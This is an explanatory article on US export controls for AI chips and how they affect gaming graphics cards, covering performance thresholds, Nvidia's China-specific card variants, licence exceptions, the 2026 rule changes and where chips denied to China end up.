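# Chip export controls and gaming graphics cards: who pays, where the chips go, and whether China's AI development is slowed

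## What do chip export controls restrict, and whom do they target?

Chip export controls forbid companies to send certain computer chips to certain countries or buyers without government permission. The United States introduced its current controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips in October 2022, aimed mainly at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The controls cover chips above set performance levels. Most of those chips go into AI companies' servers, but a few of the most powerful gaming graphics cards are fast enough to be covered too.

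### Why one kind of chip serves games and AI

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations at once. To draw one frame of a game, a computer has to work out the colour of millions of pixels, using much the same arithmetic for each. A GPU therefore has thousands of small cores that carry out the same instruction on many pieces of data. Training or running an AI model involves similar work. It consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and a GPU can do the many small multiply-and-add steps in each multiplication at the same time.

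Nvidia, the American company that sells over 80% of desktop GPUs and over 90% of those in data centres, built its AI business on this overlap. In 2006 it replaced the separate circuits for different drawing tasks with uniform cores that could do a wider range of arithmetic (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). In 2017 it added tensor cores, which do only matrix arithmetic. The first version could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps, in one clock cycle. Gaming cards have had tensor cores since 2018. Some server and gaming products use the same chip. For example, the GA102 is in both the A40, a server product, and the RTX 3090, a gaming card.

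Gaming and data-centre GPUs differ mostly in what surrounds the chip. A gaming GPU is sold to consumers on a circuit board with its own memory and cooler. A data-centre GPU goes into a server, usually next to several others. Nvidia published the figures below, except for the price of the H100, which has no public list price.

| | RTX 4090 (gaming, 2022) | RTX 5090 (gaming, 2025) | H100 (data centre, 2022) |
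|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | about 1,000 GB/s | about 1,800 GB/s | about 3,350 GB/s |
| Dedicated link to other GPUs | none | none | 900 GB/s |
| Price | $1,599 at launch | $1,999 at launch | commonly $25,000 or more in 2023 |

Memory size matters because a model's parameters, the numbers it has learned, have to sit in memory while it runs. Bandwidth is the speed at which the chip can fetch them, and a GPU does no work while it waits for data. Top data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a very wide connection to the chip, while gaming cards use GDDR, which is cheaper and slower. Developers also train large models on thousands of GPUs, which have to exchange results constantly. An H100 does this over NVLink, Nvidia's dedicated connection. Recent gaming cards have only the general-purpose slot that connects them to the rest of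 the computer, which runs at well under a fifth of the speed.

The last difference is contractual. Since 2017, Nvidia's licence for its consumer driver software has forbidden its use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. A firm that is already evading export law has little reason to respect that clause. The limits on memory and links are harder to get around because they are part of the hardware.

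### What the controls are for

When BIS revised the rules in October 2023, it restated that their purpose was to restrict exports that would "advance China's military modernization and surveillance efforts" (BIS, 2023). According to BIS, AI models trained on advanced chips can help people design and use weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and the Chinese government wants such models in order to overtake the United States and its allies militarily.

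By that reasoning, the controls target developers of advanced AI in China generally, not only the Chinese army. A model that a commercial laboratory trains for its customers can also serve a military, and nobody can tell from an order for chips what the buyer will train on them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, states that its aim is to hinder companies from "countries of concern" in using American chips "to train advanced SI models". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that replaced AI in a recent executive order.) The rule exempts one large commercial use, the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, on the ground that they do not pose the same kind of threat.

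Gamers are not listed as a target of the controls. BIS wrote in 2023 that it wanted the controls to be "as focused as possible" and had tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade. It also acknowledged that it had known in 2022 that "there may be some unintended impacts", so it had asked for public comments on the rule while already bringing it into force. One commenter warned that smaller firms would not understand the rules and would refuse legal sales to be safe. BIS disagreed that the rules were so hard to follow, but simplified parts of them.

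Controls of this kind are hard to apply without affecting bystanders, because a licence requirement generally depends on the product, the destination and the buyer's home country. A student in Shenzhen who wants a gaming card above the limit can face the same barrier as an AI laboratory, unless the rules contain an exception for such cards. Gamers, hobbyists and academics in this position are unintended users, meaning that the controls affect them although BIS has no interest in stopping them.

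### How a licence works, and why it follows the chip abroad

An exporter first checks BIS's control list, which classifies advanced AI chips as 3A090 and the boards and computers that contain them as 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends chiefly on its total processing performance (TPP), a score for calculating speed. If the combination of product, destination and buyer requires a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which decides together with other government departments. Licence exceptions allow exporters to ship certain products without an individual licence if they meet set conditions.

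An exporter's chance of getting a license depends heavily on the assumption officials start from. Under a presumption of approval, an exporter can expect a license unless officials find a problem. Many exporters never apply under a presumption of denial, where they can expect to be refused. In a case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts. When BIS moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected the change alone to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

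The obligation continues after the first sale. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can regulate exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A trader in Singapore who resells a restricted server to a buyer in Shenzhen is making a reexport and needs an American licence, even if no American is involved in the deal. Without this reach the controls would be nearly useless, because a buyer in China could order through a company in another country.

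US export controls can apply even to chips that have never been in the United States, which matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips. Under BIS's foreign direct product rule, items made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment can be subject to US controls.

Since November 2023, the controls have depended on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are shipped. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that exporters need a licence when the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example. Some exporters had begun to doubt this requirement after the government dropped a later rule, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

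### The rules since October 2022

The original controls of 7 October 2022 covered a chip only if it combined high computing speed with very fast links to other chips. They stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 in China, so Nvidia instead sold the A800 and H800 there, which were nearly the same chips with slower links.

BIS closed that route in October 2023 with a rule that took effect on 17 November. The rule dropped the condition about links, so a chip could be controlled for its calculating speed alone. It covered the A800, the H800 and a gaming card, the RTX 4090. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It presumed approval for most buyers in those countries, but denial for China.

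Nvidia then designed the H20, a chip slow enough at calculation to stay under the new limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too, and sales to China stopped. By July the government had assured Nvidia that it would grant licences. The government also reversed policy on the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw it until November 2026.

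The largest loosening came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China in return for a 25% payment to the United States. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the fastest Nvidia GPU available in the United States was 23.6 times as fast as the H20, previously the fastest one Nvidia could export. Allowing the H200 reduced that ratio to 3.54, the same as under the 2022 rules. The comparison covers single chips, ignores memory, and does not measure how many chips Chinese companies receive.

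BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the announcement into effect on 15 January 2026. Chips up to roughly the level of the H200 moved to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, subject to many conditions. The exporter has to certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that China will receive no more than half as much of the product as American customers have. The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they are exported. Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* that chips made abroad therefore have to enter the United States for testing, and would presumably incur a new 25% import tariff when they do. Reexports from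 third countries stayed under a presumption of denial.

Controls on shipment alone do little to stop a Chinese company from renting chips over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. BIS issued the November 2026 rule to stop anyone from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to a BIS press release (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of compute (calculating capacity for AI) to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which works out at about 760 H100s.

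The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later, whoever owns the chips by then. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule adds a general licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from their declared buyer or use. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this general requirement if the exporter files reports.

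The United States has been tightening China's access to chips through third countries while loosening limits on direct sales, but so far fewer chips have shipped directly than it has approved. The Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). A Commerce official testified in July that "very few" had shipped. Several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each, and Nvidia says it has now stopped shipping them to China. Some of the resistance to these sales comes from China. Flanagan and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese government told companies it would not approve H200 imports outside special cases such as research institutions.

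The approvals also seem at odds with the stated purpose of the controls. About 272,000 of the chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this raised doubts about whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Commerce replied that its January rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants. Congress may settle the matter. In mid-November lawmakers were pushing at least four bills on chip exports, and Republicans wanted to attach restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). One of the bills would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips, and another would require companies to track their chips to guard against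 smuggling.

### Two directions of flow

If Nvidia cannot sell a chip in China and it ends up in a gamer's computer in Germany instead, the control has worked for that chip, because the Chinese developer still does not have it. The gamer may be better off and Nvidia may have earned less. How often this happens affects who gains and loses from the policy, but not whether restricted chips reach China despite it.

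Suppose traders buy gaming cards, rebuild them to fit into servers and sell them to an AI company in Hangzhou. The company has gained compute that the controls were meant to keep from it, and gamers have fewer cards to choose from. Enough leaks like this would weaken the case for controlling the more powerful chips at all.

A gaming card in a server rack is a leak only if someone the controls target uses the server. A university laboratory in Ohio that fills a rack with RTX 4090s may be in breach of Nvidia's software licence, but it has not given China any chips. Server use and leaks are easy to confuse because both involve gaming hardware and a buyer nobody planned for. Sales figures do not help much in telling them apart, since a card counts as one sale whether it goes into a home computer or a server rack.

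## How does a gaming card come to be restricted?

A gaming card is restricted when its chip's total processing performance (TPP) reaches 4,800. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are above that limit, while the RTX 5080, the next card down from the 5090, is a quarter below it. Data-centre GPUs face much lower limits, so the same chip can need a licence for export to China on a server card but not on a gaming card. BIS set these limits in a rule issued in October 2023, and the government added another, on memory speed, by letter in 2025.

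### How the rule scores a chip

TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do in a second, adjusted for the length of the numbers it works on. BIS defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Datasheets already count this way, so in practice an exporter multiplies the datasheet's figure for operations per second by the number of bits.

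The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. AI developers like short numbers because a chip can usually do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. Multiplying by the bit length cancels that gain. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts.

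Nvidia's advertised figures are often twice those BIS uses. Recent tensor cores can skip some of the zeros in a matrix, which doubles their speed if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. BIS ignores this feature, called sparsity, and counts only "dense" operations. Nvidia advertises 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the RTX 4090. Without sparsity the figure is about 660.6 trillion, and multiplying 660.6 by the bit length of 8 gives 5,285.

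A card's score also depends on the clock speed used to calculate it. BIS wants the theoretical maximum performance, which it assumes is the highest figure the manufacturer claims. For the RTX 4090, that is its performance at the boost clock of 2.52 GHz. At its base clock of about 2.23 GHz, the card would score roughly 4,690 and fall outside the controls. The rule is less clear for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in every computer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that CPU makers rarely publish an operations figure, and that BIS has not told exporters which clock speed to use to calculate one.

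The rule's other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from replacing one large restricted chip with several small ones. If a designer splits a chip with a TPP of 6,400 into four chips of 1,600 each, all four are far below 4,800. But each does as much calculation per square millimetre as the original, so a limit on density can still apply to them.

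A data-centre GPU falls under the control if it meets any one of these four conditions:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Nvidia's H20 falls just outside the lower tier, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. Either a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2 would have put it in that tier.

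### The separate limit for gaming chips

If these conditions applied to every chip, BIS would control much of Nvidia's gaming range. The RTX 4070 Ti, which cost $799 at its 2023 launch, has a TPP of about 2,570 and a density of about 8.7, which would put it in the upper tier. A note in the rule exempts it, along with other chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800. BIS said it did not want the wider limits to catch more and more such chips over time.

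Nvidia's L4, a small server card, uses the same chip design as the RTX 4070 Ti but runs it more slowly to save power. The L4's TPP is about 1,940 and its density is about 6.6. Under the exemption, the L4 needs a licence for China but the faster RTX 4070 Ti does not, because Nvidia sells the L4 for servers and the RTX 4070 Ti for games.

This test does not depend on how the buyer uses the card. RTX 4080s are not data-centre GPUs under the rule, even if an internet company fills its racks with them. BIS's other rules on forbidden buyers and uses still apply to the sale.

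The rule does not define "designed or marketed". BIS seems to have known that the phrase was loose, since it asked the public to help define it more specifically when it issued the rule. The evidence is mostly what the manufacturer publishes. When CSET classified more than 900 AI chip products by TPP, density and marketing, it relied on datasheets and news articles. Nvidia can at least point to the clause in its consumer driver licence that forbids most data-centre use.

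### How Nvidia's top cards score

The 4,800 threshold predates the gaming exemption. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, under the original rule of October 2022, BIS controlled a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 GB/s. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, narrowly met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s. The RTX 4090 went on sale in the same month as the rule. It had a higher TPP than the A100, but its slot could move only about 64 GB/s, so the rule did not cover it. A year later BIS dropped the condition about links, and the card's TPP alone was enough to restrict it.

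The table gives the scores of Nvidia's top gaming cards, calculated from the company's published specifications without sparsity. Cards with a D in their names are versions for China.

| Card | Dense 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 661 trillion | 5,285 | 8.7 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 D | 588 trillion | 4,708 | 7.7 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
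| RTX 5080 | 450 trillion | 3,602 | 9.5 | 16 GB | 960 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 838 trillion | 6,704 | 8.9 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D | 594 trillion | 4,750 | 6.3 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 594 trillion | 4,750 | 6.3 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s |

Every card in the table has a density above 5.92. If Nvidia sold any of them for data centres, that card would be in the upper tier.

Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D by disabling about 11% of the RTX 4090's cores. This brought its TPP to 2% below the control threshold and made it a little slower in games, but did not change the memory. The RTX 5090 D has as many cores as the RTX 5090, and Nvidia limited only its speed on AI arithmetic. Nvidia advertises 2,375 trillion operations per second for the card, counting 4-bit operations with sparsity. Halving that figure to remove the effect of sparsity, then multiplying by 4 for the bit length, gives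 a TPP of 4,750, which is 1% below the threshold. Games depend mostly on the ordinary cores, so Chinese gamers lost very little performance.

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had threatened to restrict any chip that a company redesigned around a cut-off to let China do AI: "I'm going to control it the very next day" (PC Gamer, *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)*, 2024). But the RTX 4090 D stayed on sale, and Nvidia used the same approach for the next generation.

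The same article also shows how hard the rules are to read. BIS had published corrections that mentioned a limit of 70 "weighted TeraFLOPS". The RTX 4090 D can do 73.5 trillion operations per second by one common measure, so the magazine concluded that the card was now banned. It corrected the story after hearing from Nvidia. The limit applied to whole computer systems, used a different formula and had not changed.

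### Selling a card above the limit

Under this control, exporters need a licence to send a gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the RTX 5090, to China and many other countries, but not to Germany or Japan. In 2023, however, BIS created a licence exception for what it called consumer-grade chips with AI capabilities. The exception covers gaming chips that reach this threshold, the cards and computers that contain them, and data-centre GPUs in the lower tier. Data-centre GPUs in the upper tier, such as the H100, are not eligible.

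BIS split the exception in two in April 2024 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, Federal Register, 2024). Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) covers exports to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and exports anywhere to companies headquartered in those countries. Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) covers exports to the other countries in the 2023 rule, such as Saudi Arabia. An exporter using ACA needs a written purchase order but does not have to tell BIS in advance.

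NAC takes more work. The steps are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*:

- The exporter notifies BIS at least 25 days before shipping. The notice gives the product's TPP and performance density, and includes a datasheet or other document that shows how the manufacturer designs and markets it.
- BIS reviews the notice together with other government departments.
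- On the 25th day, BIS's online system gives the exporter either a confirmation number or an instruction to apply for a licence.
- The exporter must have a purchase order for every shipment. One notice can cover repeat shipments of the same product to the same end user, up to the quantity and value it states.

Neither version lets an exporter ignore BIS's separate rules about buyers and uses, including its blacklist of companies and its restrictions on weapons work.

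BIS expected to receive about 3,000 NAC notices a year, compared with 200 licence applications from the rule's other changes, so it seems to have intended the exception for regular use. Nvidia still stopped selling the RTX 4090 in China and designed a slower card, which suggests that it could not rely on the exception to sell there. BIS can refuse any notice, and a company that makes cards for the Chinese market needs to know months ahead that it can ship them. The system also suits retail sales badly because each notice covers one end user, while a gaming card has thousands of end users whom the exporter cannot name.

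### The RTX 5090 D V2 and the bandwidth limit

The RTX 5090 D met the TPP limit, but its memory was as large and as fast as the full RTX 5090's. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the thresholds do not cover memory size or bandwidth, although both matter a great deal for AI. Nvidia had used the same gap for the H20, which calculates slowly but has very fast memory.

The government acted on bandwidth in April 2025. The letter that stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China also required a licence for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia disclosed the letter to investors without giving a number. The Financial Times reported the numbers that month from a notice that Intel had sent to its Chinese customers. According to Intel, a chip needed a licence if it had:

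- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more,
- input and output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more, or
- a total of 1,700 GB/s or more for the two together.

The RTX 5090 D's memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s exceeds the limits in both the first and third conditions. In August 2025, Nvidia replaced the card with the RTX 5090 D V2, whose memory bandwidth is 1,344 GB/s, 4% below the memory limit of 1,400 GB/s. Its slot can carry about 128 GB/s more, for a total of about 1,472 GB/s, which is below the limit on the total. The V2's memory bandwidth is so close to 1,400 GB/s that Nvidia almost certainly designed the card to meet that limit.

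The drop in memory from 32 GB to 24 GB looks like a by-product of cutting the bandwidth. Each memory chip on these cards holds 2 GB and has its own connection to the GPU. The RTX 5090 D has sixteen of these chips, and Nvidia removed four to reduce the bandwidth by a quarter, which also reduced the capacity by a quarter. None of the three conditions that Intel described limits a card's memory capacity.

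In *Second best not good enough, says China*, Peddie (2026) argues that these cuts make the card unsuitable for serious AI work. That seems too strong. The V2 is worse for AI than the card it replaced, but it has as much memory as the RTX 4090, a third more bandwidth, and a TPP only 10% lower. Since May 2026, Chinese customs has refused to let the V2 in, so Chinese gamers cannot count on getting even this version.

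### Why the line is hard to draw

The cap of 4,800 limits what a company can gain by relabelling a chip. If BIS had exempted every chip marketed for gaming, Nvidia could have put the H100's chip on a card marketed for gaming and sold it in China without a licence. Below the cap, marketing still determines whether a chip is restricted, as with the L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti.

Numerical limits are harder to dispute, but companies can design cards to fall just under them. The RTX 4090 D, the RTX 5090 D and the V2 all come within 4% of a limit. Running an RTX 4090 D 2% faster than advertised would put it above the 4,800 limit, but the card would still be legal to sell because BIS uses the manufacturer's figure. According to CSET, companies can reduce performance in software or in the chip itself. Intel disabled an AI-related feature on some of its 2021 CPUs first in software and later physically.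 Peddie says Nvidia limits the V2's AI speed in firmware, the card's built-in software.

A lower limit would leave companies less room, but it would affect more people who only want to play games. At a limit of 3,600, BIS would also control the RTX 5080. At 2,500 it would cover the RTX 4070 Ti, and if it applied the data-centre limits to everyone, it would cover the $599 RTX 4070. BIS would also gain less from each reduction, because slower cards have less memory and are less useful for AI.

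A fixed limit catches more products as chips get faster. The RTX 4080 of 2022 had a TPP of about 3,120, and its successor, the RTX 5080, has 3,602, an increase of 15%. Two more increases of that size would bring Nvidia's second-best gaming card to the limit. Because chip designers have been adding circuits for AI to CPUs, 13 of Intel's Xeon server CPUs already appear to need a NAC notice before an exporter can send them to China, though CSET thinks BIS probably never meant to control CPUs. Each time BIS raised the limit to keep pace with gaming cards, China would be able to buy faster chips.

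A limit on memory bandwidth is useful because AI models need fast memory, and a company cannot meet the limit by slowing down the calculations alone. But games also use memory bandwidth, particularly at high resolutions. The RTX 5090 D met BIS's limit on TPP with almost no loss to gamers, while the V2 has a quarter less memory. Restrictions that affect only AI are easiest on gamers, but few parts of a gaming card are used only for AI.

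### Gaming cards under the 2026 rules

The January 2026 rule that eased H200 exports to China does not mention gaming cards, and it did not change the 4,800 threshold or the licence exception. An RTX 5090 bound for China still needs a NAC notice or a licence, while an RTX 5080 needs neither.

In principle, the top gaming cards also qualify for the more lenient review. BIS now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, counting the GDDR memory on gaming cards towards the bandwidth. The RTX 5090 is far below both limits, and its TPP is less than half that of the H200.

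In practice this route is of little use for selling to gamers. It covers only exports from the United States, and companies make most graphics cards in Asia, so they would have to ship the cards to America for testing and then back. The exporter would also have to describe the buyer's physical security and list any companies that will use the chips remotely. These requirements make sense for a data centre but little sense for a gamer in China, and a NAC notice requires much less information.

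The November 2026 rule could matter more to gamers outside China. According to Morrison Foerster, it restores the licence requirements for advanced computing items in the countries that the 2023 rule covered, and adds requirements for Singapore, Brazil and three other countries. These items include any card with a TPP of 4,800 or more. BIS wrote the 2024 version of the ACA exception for the earlier group of countries, which did not include these five. Unless BIS has widened the exception to cover them, a distributor will need a licence to supply RTX 5090s to shops in Singapore or São Paulo.

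## Do chips denied to China end up with gamers?

Some gaming cards denied to China probably end up with gamers elsewhere, but server chips almost never do. An RTX 5090 works as well in Germany as in China, so cards barred from China can go to Germany instead. The server chips that make up most of the compute denied to China are close to useless for games. When Nvidia could no longer sell them in China, it sold some to another customer and wrote off much of the rest. It could use the factory capacity to make gaming cards instead, but it earns far more from AI chips.

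### Gaming cards that lose their Chinese market

Until November 2023, Nvidia sold the same RTX 4090 in China as it did elsewhere. Once exporting the card to China required a licence, distributors could send their stock to other countries, changing little more than the packaging.

This probably freed few cards, because Nvidia soon offered China the RTX 4090 D, which used the same chip. The RTX 5090 and RTX 5090 D also share a chip, the GB202. Each GB202 that went into a D card for China was one fewer for RTX 5090s elsewhere, so the controls gave Chinese buyers a slower card without leaving many more chips for everyone else. A larger opportunity to redirect chips came in May 2026, when Chinese customs began turning away the RTX 5090 D V2, because Nvidia can use any GB202 not yet mounted on a V2 board in another product.

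Published data do not show how many cards have moved to other countries. Nvidia does not publish gaming-card sales by country, and it reports revenue by where its direct customers are headquartered. Customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong accounted for $7.9 billion, or 8% of its revenue, in the quarter to July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). If a board maker headquartered in Hong Kong buys GPUs from Nvidia and sells the finished cards in Europe, Nvidia still counts its revenue from those GPUs under China and Hong Kong.

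### Why a server chip makes a poor gaming card

The H100 has no port for a monitor. Most H100s are flat modules that fit only a special server board. Nvidia also makes a version that fits an ordinary PC slot, but it has no fans and relies on the strong airflow inside a server. A determined owner can add a fan to this version and send the picture out through a second graphics card.

The chip itself is harder to work around. Games need circuits that AI does not, such as those that turn triangles into pixels and those that trace rays of light. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia puts ray-tracing cores in its desktop and workstation GPUs but only in some data-centre ones, and the H100 has none. Only two of the H100's clusters of cores, out of 66 in the module version, can run the small programs that place shapes and colour pixels in a game.

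The Chinese hardware reviewers Geekerwan tested an H100 as a gaming card in 2023. It scored about 2,700 points in 3DMark Time Spy, a standard graphics test, slightly below the graphics built into some AMD laptop processors. An RTX 4090 scores over 30,000. In the game Red Dead Redemption 2, the H100 managed fewer than 30 frames per second at low settings. The H20 and H200 use the same chip design, so they would be no better.

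Some server cards would run games well. The L40S has a TPP of about 5,900, so it needs an export licence for China. It uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090 and has four display outputs. But it costs several times as much and would be little or no faster in games, so a gamer has no reason to buy one unless the price falls sharply.

### What happened to the unsold H20s and H200s

Nvidia's H20 is the best test of where denied chips go, because Nvidia designed it for China and then suddenly could not sell it there. In the quarter to April 2025, when the licence requirement came in, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s and took a $4.5 billion charge for "excess inventory and purchase obligations", meaning chips and parts already in stock and supplier orders it no longer needed (Nvidia, 2025).

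Accounting rules require a company to write down stock when it expects to sell it for less than it cost, so a charge like this does not mean that Nvidia destroyed the chips. If the company later finds a buyer, it can reverse some of the effect on its profits. Nvidia first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but the final figure was lower because it could reuse some materials. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company could neither sell nor repurpose the stock it had written off.

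Nvidia did sell some of its H20s. In August 2025 it reported about $650 million of H20 sales to one customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the charge. At about $12,000 per H20, that would be more than 50,000 chips. Nvidia did not name the customer, but only a data centre would have much use for so many. The US government also granted licences for some sales to China that month. According to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, sales under those licences brought in only about $60 million.

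Nvidia's accounts do not show what happened to the rest. The company reports later reversals only as a total for all its products, which was $280 million in the first half of its 2027 financial year (ended July 2026). Even if all of that related to H20s, it would be a small part of the original charge. Nothing in the accounts suggests that consumers bought any H20s.

The H200 has had a similar problem, this time mainly because of the Chinese government. Nvidia received its first H200 licence in February 2026, but China restricted imports, and the company took a $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and orders it did not expect to need. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

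Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, pending the Chinese government's approval to import them (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would cover fewer than 100,000 H200s at $25,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stock as sold or the estimate is too high. If China keeps refusing the chips, the most likely buyers are data centres in other countries, since the H200 is still a strong AI chip.

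### Where the factory capacity goes

TSMC can use the factory capacity freed by cancelled H20 orders to make gaming chips, although finished H20s cannot be turned into gaming cards. It produces the chips for both the H20 and the RTX 5090 on closely related versions of the same manufacturing process. The H20's chip measures about 814 square millimetres and the RTX 5090's about 750, so a silicon wafer yields roughly the same number of each. In principle, cancelling a million H20s could make room for about a million RTX 5090s.

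Shortly before the H20 restriction became public, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued that blocking H20 sales to China would free capacity for other chips. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. Nvidia already had more orders for AI chips than it could fill, so IFP expected it to make H100s, B200s and other advanced chips instead, for buyers in the United States and allied countries. IFP wanted the government to block the H20 orders, and the prospect of more chips for American companies helped its case, but Nvidia also had an incentive to use the capacity this way.

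The order works out to about $12,300 per H20. An RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, and board makers and shops take a share of that. An H20 costs more to make, mostly because of its HBM and the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the chip. But analysts have estimated that an H100, which has the same chip design, costs only a few thousand dollars in total to manufacture. As long as another AI company will buy the chips, Nvidia would give up thousands of dollars of profit on each one by making a gaming card instead.

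Nvidia's accounts show the same difference on a larger scale. In the quarter to July 2026, its data-centre business kept 71% of its revenue as operating profit, compared with 49% for its gaming and workstation graphics business. In the following quarter, data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue. The other 7% came from gaming cards, workstation cards, car computers and all its other products.

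Gamers could still benefit if something other than silicon wafers limits the supply of AI chips. If Nvidia had spare wafers but no HBM or packaging, it would have reason to make gaming cards, which need neither. But cancelling an H20 does not leave Nvidia short of HBM or packaging for the spare wafer, because it frees all three.

Nvidia's gaming revenue grew by 41% in the year to January 2026, which covers most of the period after the H20 restriction. This is weak evidence that gamers got the spare capacity, because the RTX 50 series went on sale at the start of that year and Nvidia credits strong demand for the new generation. Some of Nvidia's products also take more than a year to make, so a change of plan in April 2025 would have had a limited effect by the following January. Nvidia then said it expected supply shortages to hold back gaming in 2026.

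Even chips that suit gaming cards often go into other products. Nvidia uses the GB202 chip in both the RTX 5090, a gaming card, and the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card. The professional card has 96 GB of memory, three times as much as the gaming card, and sold for over $8,000 in 2025. The extra memory accounts for some of the price difference, but Nvidia can still expect to earn more from the professional card. In the quarter to July 2026, strong sales of workstation cards drove growth in Nvidia's business outside data centres, while high memory prices slowed sales of consumer PCs.

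Manufacturing defects limit how far Nvidia can shift chips towards its most expensive card. A GB202 chip has 192 blocks of cores. The RTX PRO 6000 needs 188 working blocks and the RTX 5090 needs 170, so a chip with 175 can go into the gaming card but not the top professional one. Nvidia could also put that chip in a cheaper professional card, the RTX PRO 5000, which needs 110.

### What the 2026 licences protect

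The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China has conditions meant to prevent shortages for American buyers. Some cover delayed orders and China's share of each product. Flanagan and colleagues describe another, which requires that exports to China not take factory capacity, anywhere in the world, from similar or more advanced products for American users.

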